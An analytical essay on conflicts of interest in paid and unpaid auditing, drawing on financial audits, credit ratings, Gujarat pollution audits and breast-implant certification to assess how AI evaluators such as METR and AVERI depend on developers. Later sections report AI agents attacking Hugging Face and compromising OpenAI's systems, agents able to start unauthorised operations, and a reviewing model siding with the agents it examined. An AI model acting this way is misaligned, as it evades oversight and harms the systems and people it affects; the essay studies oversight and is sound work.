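The advisers who hoped for future business endorsed their client's own valuation outright 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others. But two thirds of the changes the first group suggested moved the price further in the client's favour. An auditor's record of asking for changes is therefore weak evidence of rigour unless readers know what the changes were.

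The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not how much. On average, the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third experiment, the gap between the two sides' valuations persisted even though every adviser received a flat fee. In that experiment, 57% of the advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

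The second and third experiments gave people an openly partisan job, unlike an ordinary auditor's. Their results apply more directly to an evaluator that also advises a developer or defends it in public. No participant risked a lawsuit or the loss of a career, and such risks might make real auditors more careful.

Moore and colleagues doubt that penalties are enough. Auditors know their clients personally, while the investors who might suffer are strangers. They also feel the consequences of an unfavourable report at once, whereas punishment for a biased one is distant and uncertain. An auditor who sincerely believes a biased judgement sees no reason to correct it. Raising L in the softening inequality deters deliberate softening but may do little about such bias.

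Disclosing the conflict may not help much either. According to the Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, investors can't accurately adjust for a conflict that an auditor discloses, and disclosing it may even make the auditor more biased. The same article argues that very little ambiguity is enough for bias to appear.

AI assessments involve many ambiguous judgments. An evaluator may have to decide whether a model's advice would really help a novice make a weapon, or whether a strange answer reflects deception or confusion. The evaluator also has to decide when to stop testing. A tester who hopes that a model is safe may give up after a few failed attempts to get a dangerous answer, while a tester who suspects the model is unsafe keeps trying. Both can describe their work accurately and believe they did enough.

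### Control over scope, timing and publication

A developer can also shape a report by negotiating contract terms that limit the evaluation, even if it doesn't influence any judgement in the report. These contracts are usually confidential, so readers can't tell which limits the evaluator chose and which it had to accept.

An assessment's scope limits which problems the evaluator can find. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments using non-public information concentrate on the model, especially its ability to deceive or to help with weapons and cyberattacks. The assessors typically don't see how the company makes safety decisions or which AI systems it uses only internally. A report can therefore be right about a model but miss a serious weakness in the company. Developers are only partly responsible for these gaps, since evaluators also specialise and have few staff.

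Time limits matter most for rare failures. Suppose a model behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with time for 500 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour. With 5,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. "We found no dangerous behaviour" would be true in both cases, but it would be much weaker evidence after 500 attempts. Developers also often change their systems after an assessment without giving outsiders early access to the new version, so a report may describe an outdated version.

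A developer that can block a report can shop for a more favorable one by commissioning another assessment and keeping the first under a confidentiality clause. The right to review a draft is a lesser power with legitimate uses, because evaluators make factual mistakes and may reveal trade secrets, but it also lets the developer argue over wording. Letting an outsider check what the company removed is a partial safeguard. METR has done this with an Anthropic safety document, reading the unredacted version and then saying publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

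### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

The traditional reply to these concerns is that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. In DeAngelo's version, each client brings the auditor future profits, and an auditor caught misreporting on one client could lose the others. Simunic and Stein explain that the profits from all the clients together act as a "collateral bond". By this reasoning, large audit firms should be more independent than small ones because they have more to lose.

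In the earlier example, suppose that exposure would cost the auditor all its other clients, each worth $3 million. An auditor with 100 clients would risk losing $297 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, its expected loss would be $14.9 million, far more than the $1.2 million that softening saves. An auditor with five clients would risk $12 million, an expected loss of only $0.6 million, so it would gain by softening. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats a spread of fee income across clients as the key private incentive for good audits.

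Accounting research provides some support for the argument. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) studied 6,747 American companies whose auditors belonged to the five largest accounting firms. No client made up much of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business, measured by clients' sales. If dependence on fees made auditors lenient, offices should have been most lenient with their biggest clients.

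Reynolds and Francis instead found that, among 2,439 companies showing signs of financial distress, those that were large relative to their auditor's office were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive the next year. Large clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater damage a failed audit of a large client would do to an auditor's reputation. They treated reports on small clients as objective, so their method could not detect leniency towards clients in general.

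AI lacks most of the conditions that make this argument persuasive. An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so its collateral bond is small. Evaluators are also small organisations. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. An organisation of that size can't pay for a disaster that its report helped to cause, so L is capped however great the harm.

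A distorted AI assessment is also less likely to be exposed than a distorted financial audit. When a company goes bankrupt six months after a clean audit, people question the auditor, who had professional standards to follow. AI has few settled standards for how hard to test or how much risk is acceptable, so an evaluator who softened a finding can often defend that as a reasonable judgement. Some failures may surface years later, after many changes to the model, and others may never come to light. If a careless report misses a dangerous ability and nobody happens to misuse it, the report will appear to have been right.

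For reputation to keep auditors honest, someone must also punish bad work. DeAngelo assumes that clients won't pay full price for an auditor with a reputation for cheating. A developer has reason to avoid such an auditor only if its customers, insurers or regulators can tell good evaluators from bad ones. Most customers can't test a frontier model themselves, so many may just look for a familiar evaluator's name in the system card.

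Bolton and colleagues cite a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds a reputation with accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones. An auditor also has little to lose by damaging its reputation unless that reputation earns it something extra, such as higher fees. Competition from many new auditors could eliminate those extra earnings. Policymakers who want to expand AI auditing quickly might therefore weaken the incentive they are relying on to keep auditors honest.

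Concern for their reputation still gives AI evaluators some reason to be accurate. Specialised evaluators have little to sell besides their credibility, and many people try to break a model as soon as it is released. If an evaluator says that a public chatbot resists common tricks for bypassing its safeguards, outsiders may disprove it within days. Outsiders cannot test claims about a model that only the company can use, or about how well the company protects its models from theft. Reputation therefore gives readers the least protection on these claims, for which they depend most on the auditor.

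## What happened in other industries where companies paid their own inspectors?

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Researchers changed how half of a group of factories got their pollution auditors, then had the pollution measured again to check whether the auditors had reported it truthfully. Credit ratings, financial audits and medical device certification offer further evidence, but nobody has run a comparable experiment in those industries.

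### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers took the Indian state of Gujarat to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

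The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. Its teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all said the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

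#### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years from 2009. Chance put 233 of the factories under a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to use that firm.
- A fixed fee from a central pool: the auditor received 45,000 rupees per factory from money raised for the study. This covered the cost of a real audit and left a modest profit.
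- Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

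Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
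| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Genuine readings were widely scattered, and some were far below the limit. An auditor who makes up a number has reason to choose one that passes without looking remarkable, which would explain the cluster. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, whereas the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

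The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% without replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories they were randomly assigned to than at factories under the old system.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, reports the reduction as 28%.

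This result is less certain than the one about false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

How the regulator punished violations may explain why the dirtiest factories cleaned up most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time. It took such severe action less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. An accurate report gave a factory little reason to change unless the regulator was likely to punish the violation.

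#### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every factory in the new system got all of the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required more groups, and 473 factories were too few to give useful results for each group.

The parts may also depend on one another. If the fee were fixed but auditors were not randomly assigned, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, they could not afford to take the measurements. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the factory.

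When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors at factories under the old system were also more accurate when the colleges had recently checked their work. These results suggest that rewarding accuracy and checking auditors both help, but neither comparison was randomised.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random, and factories pay a set fee. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, a funder of the experiment, found that the regulator had still not introduced repeat measurements on site. The state was therefore using a version that the experiment had not tested and that lacked what may be the most important part of the package.

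India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment of auditors. The rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit and from reviewing their own work, but leave fees to later guidelines. It is unclear how widely random assignment will apply, because other clauses mention audits that a company assigns itself. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance.

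#### From chimneys to AI models

Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results. Similarly, an AI assessor could check another assessor's automated test by repeating it on a stored copy of the same model. Much of an AI assessment can't be checked this way. For example, if two experts disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, a third opinion doesn't show which of them was biased.

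Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators. A lottery might assign a biosecurity group to test a model for deception. When an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. That would suit AI, but it would also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

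Reforming AI auditing probably wouldn't bring as large an improvement as Gujarat's, because auditors under the old system there apparently invented readings, and there is no evidence that the established AI evaluators do this. The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems is more relevant, since it shows that an organisation's honesty can depend on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work.

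### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies moved in the opposite direction from Gujarat. In the early 1970s they began charging the issuers whose bonds they rated instead of the investors who used the ratings. The change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing ratings. Anyone who tried to sell AI assessments to readers would face the same problem.

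#### When issuers began to pay

Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to study the effect of the switch.

When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy can't easily explain the rise, because the researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

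Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A bias of that size would be hard to detect in any single rating.

However, a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that issuers share more private information with agencies they pay. It found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, compared with agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's ratings rose partly because it had more information about issuers.

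Both explanations could be true, and both may apply to AI evaluators. A contract with a developer can make an evaluator want to please the developer, but it can also give the evaluator access to a model that outsiders can't see. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which reports turned out to be right, as well as how many were favourable.

Charging investors doesn't remove the conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond may want it to have a good rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. If insurers or large customers paid for AI assessments, they might also prefer a particular result.

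According to a summary by the Review of Finance, credit rating agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to the kinds of investment that earned them the most money. In 2005 they earned two and a half times as much from structured finance, which packages loans into new securities, as from corporate bonds. The structured securities were also complicated, so honest mistakes may account for some of the optimism.

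#### When competition increased

Lawmakers and regulators had long called for more competition between rating agencies. Competition increased when Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch's market share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

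The ratings also became worse at identifying risky companies. In one estimate, where Fitch had a low market share, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a high share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch chose where to expand, so something else about those industries might have caused the decline. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies there had become harder to judge, but ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before. Shopping for ratings is also an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition gave rating agencies less reason to protect their reputations.

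Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market. Other research found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and events soon show whether their forecasts were right.

AI assessment resembles bond rating more than share analysis, because developers often pay for it and mistakes can take years to emerge. But it lacks two of the bond market's protections. Rating agencies can be judged by the default records of thousands of bonds, while AI assessors have no similar record. Agencies can also use a company's published accounts to rate it uninvited, but AI evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. A government that licensed several competing AI auditors would therefore need its own way to check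 their work.

### Enron and the American audit rules

Financial auditors usually have many more clients than AI evaluators do and much larger reputations to protect, but neither prevented the failure of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide debts and losses. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the usual argument about reputation, Andersen should not have risked its other business to indulge one client. Andersen lost nearly all its audit business in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm never recovered.

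One explanation is that the firm had little to gain from keeping Enron happy, but its Houston office had a lot to gain. Reynolds and Francis found that offices were not generally more lenient with their biggest clients, so Enron may have been an exception. But a study of average behaviour can easily miss rare disasters, which many AI audits are meant to prevent.

#### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act changed the conditions:

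- A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- Auditors may not sell certain non-audit services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. They may still give tax advice if the committee approves.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A cooling-off period of one year applies when a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client.
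- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them.

The PCAOB replaced a system in which the auditing profession largely supervised itself. Compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, fund the PCAOB, so an audit firm can't cut the regulator's budget after a bad inspection.

Some of the best evidence that inspecting auditors helps comes from countries that refused to allow PCAOB inspections. In a 2016 study, accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors it couldn't inspect. The countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat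 when auditors expected someone to check their readings.

Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered some of the files for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Repeat checks are of little use if the auditor knows in advance which work the inspector will choose.

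#### Non-audit services and rotation

The evidence on whether selling other services compromises auditors is mixed. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit work. In the same year, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a company might fail. The two studies measure different things, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from other companies in ways that affect their accounts.

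Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says that Sarbanes–Oxley's limits on non-audit services seem to have worked so far. That is hard to establish, because the law changed several rules at once and frauds as large as Enron's are rare. A ban on a service is easier to justify when the auditor would be reviewing its own work.

Mandatory rotation is also disputed. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the American securities regulator told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically. Congress required only a change of lead partner. The European Union went further in 2014 and generally limited audit firms to ten years with the same listed company, with some extensions.

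Replacing the individual auditor may work better than replacing the audit firm. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied mandatory partner rotation in China and found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often just before and just after a handover. Departing partners have a reason to fix errors if they know a successor will read their files. In Italy, where companies have long had to rotate audit firms, Mara Cameran and colleagues found higher costs and lower-quality accounts in the first years after a change. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor didn't prevent false reports, perhaps because a factory could hire another lenient firm.

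Some of these rules would be easier to apply to AI evaluation than others. An evaluator can refuse consulting work from a developer whose models it tests. Rotating the person who leads the tests would be harder, because an organisation with a few dozen staff may have only one person able to lead a particular kind of test. If developers had to change evaluators every few years, they could soon run out of qualified ones.

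An AI version of the PCAOB would also have fewer detailed standards to inspect against. Accountants work from detailed rules, so an inspector can check an audit file against them even if the audited company is doing well. Until AI auditors have similar standards, an inspector could establish whether they ran the tests they described, but would often struggle to judge whether they did enough.

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

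Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. After surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often, French inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and discovered the fraud. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

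PIP's implants carried the mark that allows medical devices to be sold in Europe. To use the mark, the company had to hire a notified body, a private certifier approved by a government. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which reviewed the implants' design file and the factory's quality system.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. During that time it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient later argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

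The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not given certifiers a general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to investigate if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and the Paris Court of Appeal decided in 2021 that it had. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

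None of this proves that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fees. A certifier with no financial tie to PIP could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and looked at the same documents. But a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to add expensive checks that the law doesn't require, especially if its rivals don't perform them.

European law now requires notified bodies, which certify products, to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test product samples. The reform changed what these certifiers examine, but manufacturers still choose and pay them, so the conflict of interest remains.

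Governments take a more direct role in auditing some other dangerous technologies. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were heavily involved in audits of aircraft safety and of cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Their study compared how audit systems are organised but didn't measure which produced better audits.

PIP's deception has a close parallel in AI. A developer could give an evaluator one version of a model and release another, either to deceive people or because engineers kept working on the model after the test. After a public release, the evaluator can at least repeat some of its tests on the version customers use, much as a laboratory could have bought an implant and analysed the gel.

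Ruling out deception requires much deeper access than evaluators usually get. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. In the meantime, auditors could ask for records the developer keeps for other purposes, such as logs of computing use. Like PIP's invoices, those records might contradict what the company tells its auditor.

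## Does free or subsidised validation make the validator independent?

Working for free removes one reason to please a developer, but it doesn't make a validator independent. The developer still controls other things the validator could lose, above all access to the next model. Most free work on frontier models is evaluation rather than validation in the strict sense, but the incentives are much the same.

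### What an unpaid evaluator can still lose

In the softening inequality, q × V > p × L, charging no fee takes future profit out of V, the value of the developer's continued cooperation. An unpaid evaluator can still lose:

- Access: without it, the evaluator can test only what the public can use.
- Free model use: a large evaluation can run up a bill that a small non-profit would struggle to pay.
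- Prestige: seeing models before anyone else makes an evaluator's work newsworthy and helps it recruit.
- Donors' goodwill: some donors may give because the evaluator works with leading developers.
- Later sales: the evaluator may hope to charge the same developer one day, and its staff may hope to work there.

Suppose three assessors face the same odds as in the earlier example. A critical report adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing the developer's cooperation, and a softened report carries a 5% chance of a $20 million loss. The values in the table are invented.

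| | Paid auditor | Unpaid, donors would stay | Unpaid, some donors want access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future profit from fees | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Free model use | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Donations that depend on access | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Total at stake (V) | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Expected cost of an honest report | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $1.2 million |
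| Expected cost of a softened report | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

An evaluator does better by being honest if its donors would keep funding it after a developer cut off its access. But if its donors want it to have access, it has as much reason to soften its report as a paid auditor. A donor can therefore protect an evaluator by promising to keep funding it even if a developer cuts it off, and a multi-year grant comes close to such a promise.

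Adan and colleagues make a similar distinction between philanthropic grants and a developer's credits, which are prepaid allowances for using its models. In their framework, the evaluator controls a grant for the funded period but only partly controls credits, because the developer can withdraw them.

Refusing fees can also raise L, the loss if someone exposes a softened report. An evaluator that raises money on its reputation for independence could lose most of its donors at once. But neither change does much to reduce bias that the evaluator doesn't notice. In the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, advisers on a flat fee still favoured their own side.

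### METR's free model use

METR takes no money from AI companies or from frontier developers' staff, but it uses "significant free tokens". Developers measure and charge for the use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Those uses create different degrees of dependence. METR can't test a model without running it, so it is reasonable for the developer to supply tokens for testing free, as a restaurant would supply food samples to a hygiene inspector. Tokens for METR's own engineering are closer to a donation, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. In its account of its funding, METR doesn't say how the tokens divide between these uses or what they are worth.

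Free access would create less dependence if evaluators could claim it as a right. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves in that direction. It calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

According to its published summary, METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. Readers depend on METR to do this because much of the relevant information may be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its funding and its relationships with developers, among other subjects. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved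 know which developer they are working with. This protects trade secrets and may shield other staff from pressure, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice a problem.

#### The Frontier Risk Report

Early in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored AI.

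METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about METR's terms with the companies. No company had the right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could silently leave the project at any time before it approved the release of that information.

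METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR less willing to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This is direct evidence that an evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on developers for access. Some of the effects are minor, since any careful editor would cut a weak claim anyway. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure matters more, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The missing comparisons also matter, because they would help anyone choosing between two developers.

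METR stands by its conclusions, including the unwelcome finding that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. Its dependence on the companies for access didn't prevent it from publishing bad news, but it did influence how METR presented the news and which companies' details readers saw. One reader commented on the report's online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

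### The terms of METR's inquiry at OpenAI

When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the investigators again worked without a fee. The terms come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*:

- Questions: the two sides agreed on seven. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.
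- Period: OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that, but this was outside the inquiry.
- Exclusions: the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate.
- Time on site: OpenAI first offered two days. It invited the investigators back twice to work with more data, which made six days in all.
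- Payment: OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000.
- Publication: the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The inquiry's scope left out some of the questions that matter most for preventing another attack, but the investigators published the exclusions. OpenAI also gave them more time and data than it had first planned, after they pointed out gaps in the material.

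OpenAI used its right to redact. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

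A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the inquiry wasn't independent because OpenAI had "broad editorial control". The published terms give OpenAI somewhat less control than that, since they let it remove non-public information but not write the findings. But almost all the evidence in such an inquiry is non-public, so OpenAI could remove most of what an investigator might want to show.

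Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. The pressure went beyond METR's own access. An investigator with no wish to return to OpenAI might still hold back so that other companies remain willing to allow outside investigations.

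The free credits created a less obvious dependence. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in a few days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Another company's model could have checked its analysis, but OpenAI might not have let the transcripts leave its systems.

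### AVERI and the double-blind test of Gemini

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Its director, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for its first two years, according to Kahn. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI. Some of these donors would benefit if audits became more common. This gives AVERI a reason to favour auditing in general, but no obvious reason to be lenient with a particular developer.

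AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest from MINT, an AI ethics research group. AVERI could lose one of these six suppliers and carry on, but a reputation for hostile reports might lead several to stop providing credits at once.

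AVERI also takes donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, while METR would refuse them from current employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. They may well want tough reports on their employers, but many such employees hold shares, so the money they give still depends on their company's success. Both rules exclude executives, who have the most power to reward or punish an evaluator, but only METR's excludes other current employees with a stake in the company.

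#### How the test worked

In January AVERI said it wanted to develop standards and had no interest in conducting audits itself. But in August it ran an unpaid pilot evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, to test a new method.

The method addresses a problem of mutual distrust. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's servers has to send its questions there, and the developer could train future models on them. If the developer instead handed over the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), someone could copy them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes software that aims to keep both secrets:

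1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that would run.
2. Each side sent its material in encrypted form to a protected part of a computer in Google's cloud. Google supplied the model, and AVERI supplied unpublished questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks.
3. The hardware produced evidence that the protected area was running the agreed code.
4. The model answered the questions there, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

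The pilot fell short of the full design. Some of Google's proprietary code remained, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that ran. Google's services also helped verify the hardware's evidence, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. OpenMined, the non-profit behind the software, lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early funders.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. Neither side published a safety score, which is defensible for a trial of a method because a score from a small test could mislead people. As a result, though, the public knows the test took place but not how the model did.

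The term "double-blind" could give readers too much confidence. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the real drug, so their hopes can't bias the results. But AVERI knew it was testing Google's model. The method protects each side's secrets, but it doesn't address an evaluator's wish to stay on good terms with the developer, and it doesn't settle who decides whether to publish.

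### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI also test models without charging developers. Taxpayers fund them, so a developer can't threaten their budgets. But both have relied mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation to see unreleased models, so they share some of METR's dependence on developers for access.

Government institutes also answer to politicians, whose priorities change. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that wants a company's technology and investment may not welcome a harsh report on that company from its own institute.

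The US Commerce Department renamed its own institute CAISI that June. One of CAISI's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an advocacy threat under the accountants' scheme, because the same body tests American models and defends American companies' interests abroad. None of this shows that either government has changed a test result.

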